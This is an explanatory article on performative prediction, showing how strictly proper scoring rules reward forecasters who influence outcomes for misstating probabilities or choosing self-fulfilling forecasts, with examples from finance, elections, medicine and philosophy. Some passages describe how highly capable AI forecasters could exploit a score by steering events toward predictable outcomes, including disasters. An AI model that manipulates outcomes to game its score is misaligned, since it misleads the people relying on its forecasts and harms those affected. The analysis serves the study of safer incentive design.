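For yes-or-no events, the proof follows from the condition derived above that an honest forecast can be optimal only if the forecaster has no stake at the fixed point or the response function is flat there. Under the Brier score, having no stake requires f(0.5) to equal 0.5, which has probability zero when f(0.5) has a continuous distribution. In the other case, the curve must have zero slope where it meets the diagonal. A single number p must then satisfy two conditions, which happens with probability zero for a random curve. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Gaussian processes, a standard way of generating random smooth curves, restricted to curves that stay between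 0 and 1.

The theorem applies only to forecasters who have at least some influence on the outcome. A weather forecast has none, so its response function is flat everywhere, and the theorem assumes that a randomly drawn response function has zero probability of being flat. The theorem also doesn't cover governments that act at a fixed threshold, because their reactions jump there, or fixed points at 0 or 100%, where a forecaster who can bring about certainty gets a perfect Brier score by announcing it truthfully. If the honest forecast is 70%, then 70.001% and 85% both count as failures of honesty. The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence and on the scoring rule.

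Finding the best-scoring forecast also takes knowledge that a forecaster may lack. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, stability is easier to verify than optimality. The analyst can verify that 70% is stable by announcing it repeatedly and seeing how often such companies succeed, but verifying that 85% is optimal requires knowing what would happen after every other announcement. Much less knowledge is needed just to improve on the honest score. An analyst who knows only that optimistic forecasts help companies raise money can do so by announcing 71% instead of an honest 70%.

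### Why this is an impossibility result

Some forecasts affect the event and some don't, and the principal often can't tell in advance which will, so a reliable scoring rule would have to reward honesty in both cases. When the forecast can't affect the event, only a strictly proper rule always rewards honesty, by definition. But Proposition 1 shows that every strictly proper rule rewards dishonesty for some response functions. So no rule based on one forecast and one outcome can guarantee honest forecasts in both cases.

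The principal could avoid this problem if she knew enough about the response function. In the analyst's case, she could use the Brier score and subtract 0.4 if the company succeeds. This cancels the analyst's stake at 70% and makes 70% the best forecast under the response function above. The new rule is still strictly proper, because the deduction depends only on the outcome. But to set the deduction at 0.4, the principal has to know that the fixed point is 70%, which is what she was paying the analyst to find out. If the fixed point were 30%, the same deduction would strengthen the incentive to understate.

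Removing the reward for predictability requires a flat generator, which gives every forecast the same score and so also removes the incentive for honesty. Boeken and colleagues therefore set constant scores aside as trivially proper. A principal who wants to penalise error without rewarding predictability needs more information than a single outcome provides, such as a record of many similar cases.

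*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* models audits that a forecaster is more likely to fail the further the forecast is from the truth. Failing costs the forecaster money. Adding these audits to a strictly proper score reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance between the forecast and 70%, the analyst's best forecast falls from 85% to about 74.3%. A larger penalty brings it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty brings it to exactly 70%, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

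Combining audits with a fixed salary does work in this model, because the analyst then has no stake in the company's success and can only lose by departing from the truth. The solution depends on auditors who can tell how far a forecast was from the truth, but the paper points out that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one. The paper also leaves open how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

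The meaning of "self-fulfilling" affects how serious the problem looks. Oesterheld and colleagues use the term for any fixed point, which includes a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow, although the sun would rise whatever anyone forecast. In ordinary usage, as in Merton's, the prophecy has to help cause the event. It is therefore clearer to keep the term for cases with at least two fixed points, or with forecasts that come close to being fixed points. When there is only one fixed point, the forecaster can't pick the best-scoring of several true forecasts. But the analyst's example has only one fixed point, and the best-scoring forecast still misses the truth by 10.5 points.

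The 2025 impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues extends the problem to conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each action the principal might take. They assume that the forecast affects the event only through the choice of action, so a correct set of forecasts always exists and doesn't change with the announcement. Their theorem covers any score that can be higher for a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event than for a correct forecast of a hard one. For each such score, there is a decision rule (a way of turning forecasts into actions) under which the forecaster does best by misstating the probability for an action that the principal may then take. In an example from Boeken, an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. The correct forecasts lead the principal to take the first action, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of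 −0.25. Announcing 40% for both leads to the second action and an expected score of −0.21, even though the forecast for that action is 15 points too high. Influence over the principal's choice is therefore enough to give the forecaster a reason to misstate probabilities, even if the forecast has no other effect on the event. The proof covers choices that are partly random, but it relies on a peculiar decision rule that favours the easier action only in response to one particular wrong forecast. It therefore doesn't rule out scores designed for a principal who chooses actions more sensibly.

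## Which self-fulfilling forecast earns the most?

When several forecasts would be accurate if announced, the forecaster can choose among them, and a scoring rule gives some of them higher expected scores than others. The newspaper's bank-run forecast has three such fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues chose a response function for this example that gives the chance of a run after any forecast, and this chance determines the forecast's expected Brier score.

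| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The newspaper earns most by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast makes the chance of a run 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. It scores 0 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected score is −0.054. The newspaper could have published a true forecast of 10%, and the bank would probably have survived, but the expected score would have been lower, at −0.09.

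The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same Brier score, because the score treats "yes" and "no" alike. If the newspaper is willing to exaggerate, it can earn more with an alarming forecast than with a reassuring one. Alarming forecasts can raise the chance of a run from 90% to 94.6%, but reassuring forecasts can only lower it from 10% to about 8.1%, and the best of them, about 3%, earns −0.078. The logarithmic score also favors an alarming forecast, but its infinite penalty for being certain and wrong rules out 100%. Its best forecast is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

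### Why a forecast in the middle never wins

The 60% forecast earns far less than the other two honest forecasts. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues show in Proposition 4 that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point between other fixed points never has the highest expected score among them.

The proof uses only the shape of the generator G. An honest forecast of p earns G(p), the height of the curve at p. Since G is strictly convex, its height at 60% is below the chord drawn from 10% to 90%. The 60% forecast is five eighths of the way along that chord, so

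G(0.6) < 3/8 × G(0.1) + 5/8 × G(0.9).

The right side is an average of two scores, so it can't be higher than both. At least one of the two outer forecasts must therefore earn more than the 60% forecast. The same argument works for any fixed point with others on both sides.

The sign of the forecaster's stake in the event shows which other fixed points are sure to earn more. If the stake is positive, every higher fixed point earns more, because the curve lies above its tangent line and the tangent slopes upwards. If the stake is negative, every lower fixed point earns more. A fixed point in the other direction earns more only if it is far enough away. At 60%, for example, the Brier score gives the newspaper a stake of 0.2 in a run, so any higher fixed point would earn more. The 10% forecast is far enough below 60% to earn more too, but a fixed point at 45% would have earned slightly less.

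With three possible outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each outcome. Imagine a rubber band stretched around all the fixed points. Any fixed point inside the band, or partway along one of its straight edges, is a weighted average of the fixed points at the band's corners, so at least one of those corner points scores higher. The corner points are called the *extreme points* of the set, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring honest forecast is always one of them, whatever the number of outcomes.

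Suppose three video formats compete and customers buy the one they expect to win. A forecast of 80% for one format and 10% for each of the others could come true whichever format it favors, and so could an even split. If the score is the negative sum of the squared errors over the three outcomes, each lopsided forecast has an expected score of −0.34 and the even split has −0.67. A forecaster would avoid the even split, although it is just as true, but would have no reason to prefer one format over another.

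### Predictable, extreme or harmful?

This result is easy to overstate if we confuse three claims: that a forecaster who maximises a proper score prefers extreme probabilities, that they prefer predictable outcomes, and that they prefer bad outcomes.

The claim about extreme probabilities follows from Proposition 4, but "extreme" only means the lowest or highest of the available fixed points. If the fixed points are 40%, 50% and 55%, the Brier score favours 40%, which is not a confident forecast. The claim about predictable outcomes holds for honest forecasts under any rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do. These rules give the highest expected score to the fixed point furthest from 50%. A rule that treats "yes" and "no" differently can favour a 40% chance over a 10% chance, so the principal can influence which fixed point the forecaster chooses.

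The mathematics doesn't support the third claim. The newspaper's score depends on its forecast and on whether a run happens, not on the harm to depositors. If the forecast were about the bank's survival instead, with the same response function, the numbers in the table would stay the same. The newspaper would then earn the most by announcing that the bank is certain to survive, which would make its survival 94.6% likely.

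Harm and predictability do coincide in an important class of cases. Suppose someone gets help only if the forecast of a good outcome is above a threshold, perhaps because help is scarce. Without help the chance of a good outcome is a, and with help it is b, which is higher. If the threshold lies between a and b, both figures are fixed points. The Brier score favours the forecast that leads to no help whenever

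a + b < 1.

If help raises the chance from 20% to 40% and the threshold is 30%, a forecast of 20% earns −0.16 and a forecast of 40%, which leads to help, earns −0.24. If help raises the chance from 60% to 85% and the threshold is 70%, a forecast of 60% earns −0.24 and a forecast of 85%, which leads to help, earns −0.1275. The incentive therefore favours helping people whose prospects with help are good over people whose prospects are poor even with help. In both cases the best-scoring forecast is completely honest, because small changes in the forecast on either side of the threshold don't affect whether help is given.

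Withdrawing life support is an extreme case because death is then almost certain. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* accepts that withdrawing treatment from a comatose patient with a poor prognosis can be highly reasonable, but points out that if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody can learn from the mistake. Doctors aren't paid according to their Brier scores, but a hospital that chose between prognostic methods by their past accuracy would have reason to favour one that led to more withdrawals, since each withdrawal makes a pessimistic forecast come true.

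One way to check such forecasts is to study patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and who were kept on life support without withdrawal in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome (moderate disability at worst). Single warning signs were sometimes misleading. Doctors had tested the reflexes of 29 of these 33 patients in the first week, and 5 had lacked pupil and corneal reflexes. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from those five because of that sign, the forecasts of a poor outcome would have looked correct.

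No patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome. This suggests that forecasts based on several signs would mostly come true even if doctors didn't act on them. The study isn't conclusive, because it left out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn early. Goetze and colleagues found that those patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly.

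### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecast can also do harm when nobody is trying to maximise a score. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a predictor, even when nobody knows why it succeeds. Doctors often decide whether to adopt a model based on such a history. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this practice causes harm.

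In their simplified setting, patients belong to one of two groups, and doctors initially treat either everyone or no one. Researchers then fit a model to past records, and doctors start treating only patients whose predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold. The outcome may be good, such as surviving a year, or bad, such as a heart attack.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy mainly by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. This is different from using the term to mean a fixed point.

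Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical center wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves treatment for those with the longest survival predicted by a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

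Suppose the two groups are the same size, with these chances of surviving six months:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 55% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

When the center treated everyone, average survival was 50%. The model correctly predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% for the others, and its AUC was 0.60. With a treatment threshold of 50%, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival drops to 20%, which lowers average survival to 40%. The AUC nevertheless rises to 0.71, because the groups are now easier to tell apart. The average Brier score also improves, from −0.24 to −0.22, even though the prediction of 40% is now wrong. If researchers retrain the model on the new data, it will predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. That forecast is a fixed point, and it improves the Brier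 score again, to −0.20, but survival does not improve.

The formal result covers many such cases. If a treatment improves the chance of a good outcome in both groups, and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC can't fall. This holds however well or badly the model performed on past patients, as long as neither outcome is certain in either group. Patients are worse off when doctors have withdrawn a treatment from a group it helped, or given one to a group it harmed. This condition and the first can hold together without extreme treatment effects. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

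Checking calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, since only 20% of patients given a 40% forecast survive, but it wouldn't show whether the change is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment must have left every group's outcomes unchanged. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it has no effect. A calibrated model that improves outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, at least until someone retrains it.

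These exact results assume a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated all patients alike, and few hospitals have such a policy. The underlying problem remains without those assumptions, because checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't show what would have happened if the model hadn't been used, which is needed to measure its benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that guidance from American and European medical regulators on monitoring AI-based tools focuses on predictive performance instead.

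### When a self-fulfilling forecast is welcome

The AUC can also rise when care improves. Suppose the medical center had never offered radiotherapy and now starts giving it to patients with a good predicted outcome. Survival rises from 55% to 60% in the slow-growing group and stays at 20% in the other. Average survival rises from 37.5% to 40%, and the AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.71. After deployment, this center and the one that harmed its patients both record 60% survival in one group and 20% in the other, so we can tell which center's patients gained only by knowing each center's earlier policy.

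Self-defeating forecasts produce some of the best results. Suppose one group has a 40% risk of a heart attack and another of the same size has a 10% risk. A model identifies the first group, doctors prescribe a drug, and that group's risk falls to 20%. The overall share of patients who have heart attacks falls from 25% to 15%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it. Self-defeating forecasts can also be harmful. In an example from *prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, forecasts that pneumonia patients are at low risk seem accurate but mislead triage decisions, which makes the forecasts false.

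Perdomo calls the influence of social predictions "a feature, not a bug", since people predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. A principal who cares mainly about the outcome could reward the forecaster for the outcome itself, an objective that Perdomo notes the theory of performative prediction allows. A newspaper paid only when the bank survives would forecast a run at just under 1%, which lowers the chance of a run to its minimum of about 8.1%. Depositors couldn't rely on that forecast, because it understates the risk. The honest forecast of 10% would give them a number they could trust while raising the chance of a run by less than two percentage points.

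A newspaper paid by the Brier score has no reason to choose either of these forecasts. Its choice depends on which outcomes it can make nearly certain. A forecaster with more influence has more such outcomes to choose from, and some of them may be disasters. This is a central worry about using highly capable AI systems as forecasters.

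## How large is the error, and can a better scoring rule shrink it?

If forecasters with influence exaggerated by only a fraction of a percentage point, principals could ignore the problem. The analyst in the earlier example was off by 10.5 points. The condition for a best forecast, rearranged, shows where that number comes from. For any best forecast strictly between 0 and 100%,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

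The error equals the strength of influence at p (the slope of f), times the forecaster's stake in the event (G′), divided by the curvature of the generator (G″). Oesterheld and colleagues derive an upper limit from this in their Theorem 3. If the slope of f never exceeds L in size, the error is at most L times the largest value of |G′|/G″. The limit also holds when the best forecast is exactly 0 or 100%.

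For the Brier score, this ratio is the distance of the forecast from 50%. It can't exceed 0.5, which limits the error to L/2. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is p(1 − p) × |log(p/(1 − p))|. It peaks at about 0.224, for forecasts of 17.6% and 82.4%, so the worst error is less than half as large. (Oesterheld and colleagues give these limits as 0.707L and 0.316L. They write a yes-or-no forecast as a pair, p and 1 − p, and measure the straight-line distance between pairs. Moving p by one point also moves 1 − p by one point, so their distances are √2 times as large.)

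The analyst's influence is 0.3. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 85% is 35 points from 50%, so the error is exactly 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 79.5%, which produces a true chance of about 72.8%. The error is 6.6 points, just below the limit of 6.7.

A principal who knows only that the influence is at most 0.3 can use the same formula to bound a forecast's error after hearing it. If a Brier-scored analyst announces 52%, the truth is within 0.6 percentage points, but it could be up to 10.5 points away if the analyst announces 85%. The principal therefore has more reason to doubt confident forecasts than cautious ones.

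An error that is small in percentage points can matter when the event is rare. Suppose the only true forecast of a disaster is 1%, and the slope is 0.1. The best forecast under the logarithmic score is about 0.64%, which makes the true chance 0.96%, so the forecast understates the risk by a third. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 0%, which makes the true chance 0.9%. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an early version of the same work, Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues (2022) count the logarithmic score's strong discouragement of false certainty as an advantage.

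### Distance from the fixed point

The analyst's forecast of 85% is 10.5 points from the truth it produces but 15 points from the only forecast that would have come true. Theorem 4 connects the two distances. The distance from p to the fixed point p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Since p* equals f(p*), the second part is at most L times the distance from p to p*. Solving for that distance gives

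|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L).

For the analyst this is 10.5/0.7 = 15 points, so the limit is exact. The table gives the largest possible values in percentage points.

| Strength of influence | Brier: error | Brier: distance to fixed point | Logarithmic: error | Logarithmic: distance to fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 11.2 | 22.4 |

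As L approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − L) grows without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the distance can become almost as large as possible under any strictly proper rule. In one of their constructions, the event's chance is 2.4% if the forecaster announces 0%, rises by 0.97 points for each point of the forecast, and stays at 80% for forecasts of 80% or more. The only fixed point is 80%, where an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.16. Announcing 0% gives a better expected score, −0.024, because that forecast is only 2.4 points from the truth, but it lowers the event's chance from 80% to 2.4%.

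### Errors in simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations with linear response functions to study how large errors usually are and whether any reach the upper limit. For two outcomes, they set f(p) = p* + α(p − p*) and, for each slope α from 0 to 1, looked for the fixed point p* that made the error largest. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error reached the limit under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score with a slope of 0.3, for example, the worst fixed point is about 78.6%. The forecaster then announces 100%, which makes the true chance 85%.

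Above a slope of 0.5, the largest error falls again, because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that even extreme forecasts are nearly accurate. If the fixed point is 50% and the slope is 0.9, a Brier-scored forecaster who announces 100% makes the event 95% likely. The forecast is off by just 5 points, so a principal who checked only its accuracy would find little wrong with it.

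For five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 worlds with random response functions. For each world, they drew five lists of probabilities, one for each outcome that the forecaster might announce as certain, with every possible list equally likely. A forecast that spread its probability over several outcomes produced the corresponding average of the lists. The computer found the best Brier-scored forecast within two minutes in 948 worlds, and they dropped the other 52.

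Inaccuracy is measured here as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities, so an inaccuracy of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The average inaccuracy was 0.100. A quarter of the forecasts had an inaccuracy below 0.042, half were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.152.

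The strength of influence predicted these errors poorly. Its correlation with inaccuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.41 for the distance between the fixed point and an even split over the five outcomes. The limit based on L alone, 0.894L, exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. A tighter limit that also uses the forecast's distance from an even split exceeded the actual error by only 0.06, but the principal can calculate this limit only after hearing the forecast.

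These simulations show that the two-outcome limits can't be improved for slopes up to 0.5, and that sizeable errors don't require a specially constructed world. They don't show how large the errors in real forecasts would be. The average of 0.100 depends on how the researchers drew their worlds, in which announcing that one outcome was certain could make any outcome likely. Few published forecasts have that much influence. Linear functions also leave out thresholds and, except in degenerate cases, worlds with several fixed points. Theorem 3 covers curved response functions if the principal knows their steepest slope, but it doesn't limit the error when the response jumps.

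### A rule with a small error

Machine learning engineers often add a penalty for extreme parameters to the loss, a technique called regularisation. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this can bring the optimal model close to the stable one. Oesterheld and colleagues reject it for forecasts because the resulting score is no longer proper, so even forecasters with no influence would misreport.

A strictly proper rule can do better. The limit on the error depends on the rule only through the ratio of stake to curvature, so the principal needs a curve whose curvature is large relative to its slope at every forecast. The exponential curve G(p) = exp(Kp) has slope K exp(Kp) and curvature K² exp(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. With K = 10 and L = 0.3, the error is at most 3 percentage points.

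In the analyst's case, the best forecast falls from 85% to about 74.3%, and the true chance is then 71.3%. The principal can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a large enough K, provided she knows an upper limit on the strength of influence (Theorem 5).

The drawback is that the size of the payments varies greatly with the forecast. With K = 10, a forecast of 70% pays about 4,387 if the event happens and −6,580 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 30% pays about 161 or −40. The principal can rescale all these amounts, but their proportions stay the same. The forecaster's expected loss from misstating a probability by a given amount is proportional to exp(Kq), where q is the true probability. This loss is exp(K/6) times as high when q is two thirds as when it is one half, which is about 5 times for K = 10 and about 17 million times for K = 100.

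Under such a rule, a human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for probabilities near two thirds and only cents for those near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI system trained with the rule could become much worse at predicting probabilities near one half, where errors barely change its score. In the early version of their work, they also mention numerical problems in training.

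Theorem 6 shows that no scoring rule can keep the error small without stakes that grow exponentially. The proof uses self-defeating forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has a positive stake in the event, and announcing a slightly lower number makes the event more likely. The lower number also reduces the stake, and the rule can keep the forecaster close to the truth only if this reduction is large enough. If L is 1 and the principal tolerates an error of one point, the stake has to grow by at least half over every two points of probability, which multiplies it by about 130 over 24 points. If she tolerates only a tenth of a point, it has to grow that much over every fifth of a point, which multiplies it by more than 10²¹ over the same range. Where the stake is negative, the same argument works in the other direction. The exponential rule's stakes grow faster than this lower bound, so the theorem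 doesn't establish how small the stakes can be.

### Choosing which outcome to favour

When there are several true forecasts, or fixed points, the exponential rule rewards the highest one most, because exp(Kp) rises with p. The principal can favour the lowest one instead by using exp(−Kp), which has the same limit on error.

The choice makes a large difference to the bank in the newspaper example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper is scored by exp(10p), it scores best by announcing about a 97.5% chance of a run, which makes a run 93.8% likely. Under the reversed rule, it scores best by announcing about 6.3%, which makes a run 8.8% likely. Under the Brier score, the newspaper announced that a run was certain.

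A much simpler rule can also favour a chosen outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* uses G(p) = p² to favour "yes" and (1 − p)² to favour "no". The first is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the event happens. But the bonus raises the forecaster's largest possible stake, and the limit on the error doubles from L/2 to L. Under (1 − p)², the newspaper would announce about a 2% chance of a run when the true chance is 8.1%. The bank would be about as safe as under the reversed exponential rule, but the forecast would mislead depositors by 6 percentage points instead of 2.5.

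A principal with no preference between the outcomes can add the two exponential curves, centred on 50%, to get a symmetric rule with the same limit on error. The forecaster then favours the fixed point furthest from 50%, as under the Brier score. No strictly proper rule removes the forecaster's preference among fixed points. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes that AI forecasters report a set of probabilities determined by a preset rule, so that they have no choice about what to report.

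### Why three outcomes are harder

With three or more outcomes, the principal can no longer make the error as small as she likes. According to Theorem 7, for every strength of influence there is some size of error that no proper scoring rule for three outcomes can rule out.

Suppose the leading candidate in an election has a 60% chance of winning and two challengers have 20% each, and that only a forecast with these numbers would be accurate once announced. If a forecast puts one challenger ahead of the other, the two start attacking each other, which helps the leader. Each percentage point of gap between the challengers in the forecast raises the leader's chance by 0.2 points and lowers each challenger's by 0.1 points.

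If the score adds up squared errors over the three candidates, the forecast with the best expected score gives the leader about 63.6%, one challenger 27.3% and the other 9.1%. Given that forecast, the true chances are 63.6%, 18.2% and 18.2%. The forecaster is right about the leader but misstates each challenger's chances by 9 points, because the false gap between them makes the leader more likely to win and the election easier to predict. The expected score is −0.545, compared with −0.56 for the honest forecast.

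Changing the rule doesn't solve this in general, and the shape of the generator helps explain why. The generator is like a bowl standing on the triangle of possible forecasts. Its level curves join forecasts that would earn the same if they were true. The forecaster gains if the true probabilities move uphill, and at first neither gains nor loses if they move along a level curve. In the election, the false gap between the challengers starts as a move along a level curve, and the voters' reaction moves the true probabilities uphill.

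To deter this, the bowl would have to curve sharply along the level curve relative to its uphill slope. With two outcomes, the forecast can only move up or down a single line, and the exponential rule makes the curvature on that line large relative to the slope. With three outcomes, the curvature along a level curve equals the uphill slope times how sharply the level curve bends, so making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because it raises the curvature and the slope in the same proportion. Only tightly bent level curves would help, but a level curve that encloses a large part of the triangle must have a fairly straight stretch. The proof uses such a stretch, on a level curve around the middle of the triangle, to construct a response function that works like the one in the election.

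The proof establishes only a small unavoidable error. For weak influence, this error is about 0.013L, while the Brier score's limit for three outcomes is about 0.82L. At L = 0.3, these are distances of roughly 0.004 and 0.24. The theorem therefore rules out perfect accuracy but leaves open whether some rule for three outcomes could be far more accurate than the Brier score.

### Adding audits

All of these rules use only the forecast and a single outcome. With a record of similar cases, the principal could instead score an estimate of the error alone, as Boeken and colleagues propose. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan gives the principal an audit of each forecast instead.

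The further a forecast is from q, the event's probability before the forecast is made, the more likely the forecaster is to fail an audit and be penalised. The forecast then changes that probability in one of two ways. Under *drift*, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the analyst's case. Under *reversion*, a confident forecast pulls it towards one half, as in the election where the favourite's supporters stay at home.

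Chan proves that no finite penalty is enough to make q the best forecast under a strictly proper score, unless q is 0, 50% or 100%. Even bringing the best forecast close to q can take a large penalty. Suppose the analyst's chance of failing an audit equals the squared distance between the forecast and 70%. An error of 15 points then leads to a failed audit about 2% of the time, and an error of one point about once in 10,000 audits. To hold the analyst's exaggeration to one point, the penalty would have to be 5.6 times the worst possible Brier loss. Real auditors would probably not notice a one-point error, and then even a huge penalty wouldn't deter it.

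The choice of scoring rule still matters when there are audits, but no rule is best in every case. Chan compared three strictly proper rules: the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. Under reversion, the logarithmic score produced forecasts further from q than the other two did. Under drift, none of the three was closest for every value of q. A principal who doesn't know how people will react therefore has trouble choosing among them.

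Dividing the score by ten has the same effect on the best forecast as multiplying the penalty by ten. Shrinking the score all the way to zero gives Chan's solution, a fixed salary combined with audits. Even a small penalty then makes 70% the analyst's best forecast. Human forecasters take part for the salary, and the audits are their only reason to be accurate.

The solution works because Chan assumes that the chance of failing an audit depends on the forecast's distance from q and is zero only at q. Under drift, q is also the fixed point, so an audited forecaster announces a probability that stays accurate. Under reversion, q usually isn't the fixed point. In the election, a salaried forecaster who wants to pass the audit announces the favourite's original chance of 90%, although only a forecast of 77.7% would match the favourite's chance after the announcement. To reward a forecast of 77.7%,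 the auditors would also have to know how voters react to forecasts.

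## What should a rational person believe when believing makes it so?

A person's belief can change the odds of an event even when the person announces nothing. For example, a jumper who expects to fall may fall because of that expectation. An analyst can announce 85% while privately believing 74.5%, but the jumper has no announcement separate from the belief. Philosophers use proper scoring rules to ask which belief is rational in such a case.

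They start from epistemic utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes as an attempt to establish norms for belief with arguments modelled on decision theory. Beliefs come in degrees, called *credences*, from 0 to 100%. In the most popular version of the theory, accuracy alone makes a credence good, and a strictly proper score such as Brier's can measure it. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that early work in the field considered only events whose probabilities don't depend on the credence a person adopts. McCarthy likewise assumed that a forecast doesn't affect the probability of the event it predicts. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped the assumption of independence and described several cases in which the theory seems to go wrong.

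### Leap, Promotion and Imps

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers employees without confidence, and she can't hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will get a promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

| Credence | Leap: chance of success | Leap: expected Brier score | Promotion: chance of success | Promotion: expected Brier score |
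|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | −1 |
| 20% | 20% | −0.16 | 80% | −0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.16 | 20% | −0.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | −1 |

Every credence in Leap is a fixed point, because Bob's chance of success equals his credence x, whatever x is. His expected score is −x(1 − x), which is highest when he is certain of success or certain of failure. These two credences score equally, so the score gives him no reason to prefer the one that gets him across the chasm to the one that makes him fall.

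In Promotion, 50% is the only fixed point and also has the highest expected score. The fixed point scores best because, at 50%, Alice gets the same Brier score whether or not she is promoted. If the score included a bonus of 1 for getting the promotion, her best credence would be 33%, although her chance of promotion would then be 67%.

Imps is the hardest of the three cases. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each comes out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is give a credence of 50% to each coming out, so her squared errors over the eleven beliefs add up to 2.5, for a score of −2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all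 ten are sure to come out. She can predict that perfectly, so her only error is about the child she can see, and her score rises to −1.

Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe. Under the Brier score, accepting it improves the score only if the summerhouse holds at least five children, but Konek and Levinstein note that someone could construct a similar case for any measure of accuracy.

Emily's false belief improves her score by making her other beliefs more accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their results need only one yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a patient's confidence affects her chance of recovery just as the analyst's forecast affected the company's chance of success. Her best-scoring credence is then also 85%, but if she knows how her confidence affects her recovery, she knows that her chance at that credence is 74.5%. She would therefore violate the widely accepted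 rule that credences should match known chances, whereas the analyst only has to publish a number she doesn't believe.

### Counting what a belief brings about

Greaves compared several ways to choose a credence, including versions of the two main theories of rational action. Under *evidential* decision theory, people weigh each outcome by its probability given that they perform the act. Under *causal* decision theory, they count only what the act would bring about. In the epistemic versions, the act is adopting a credence and the payoff is that credence's accuracy.

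An evidential believer chooses the performatively optimal credence, the p with the best S(p, f(p)). In Greaves's three cases, a causal believer does the same, because the credence causes the chance. Both theories lead Bob to a credence of 0 or 100%, Alice to one of 50%, and Emily to deny that she sees a child.

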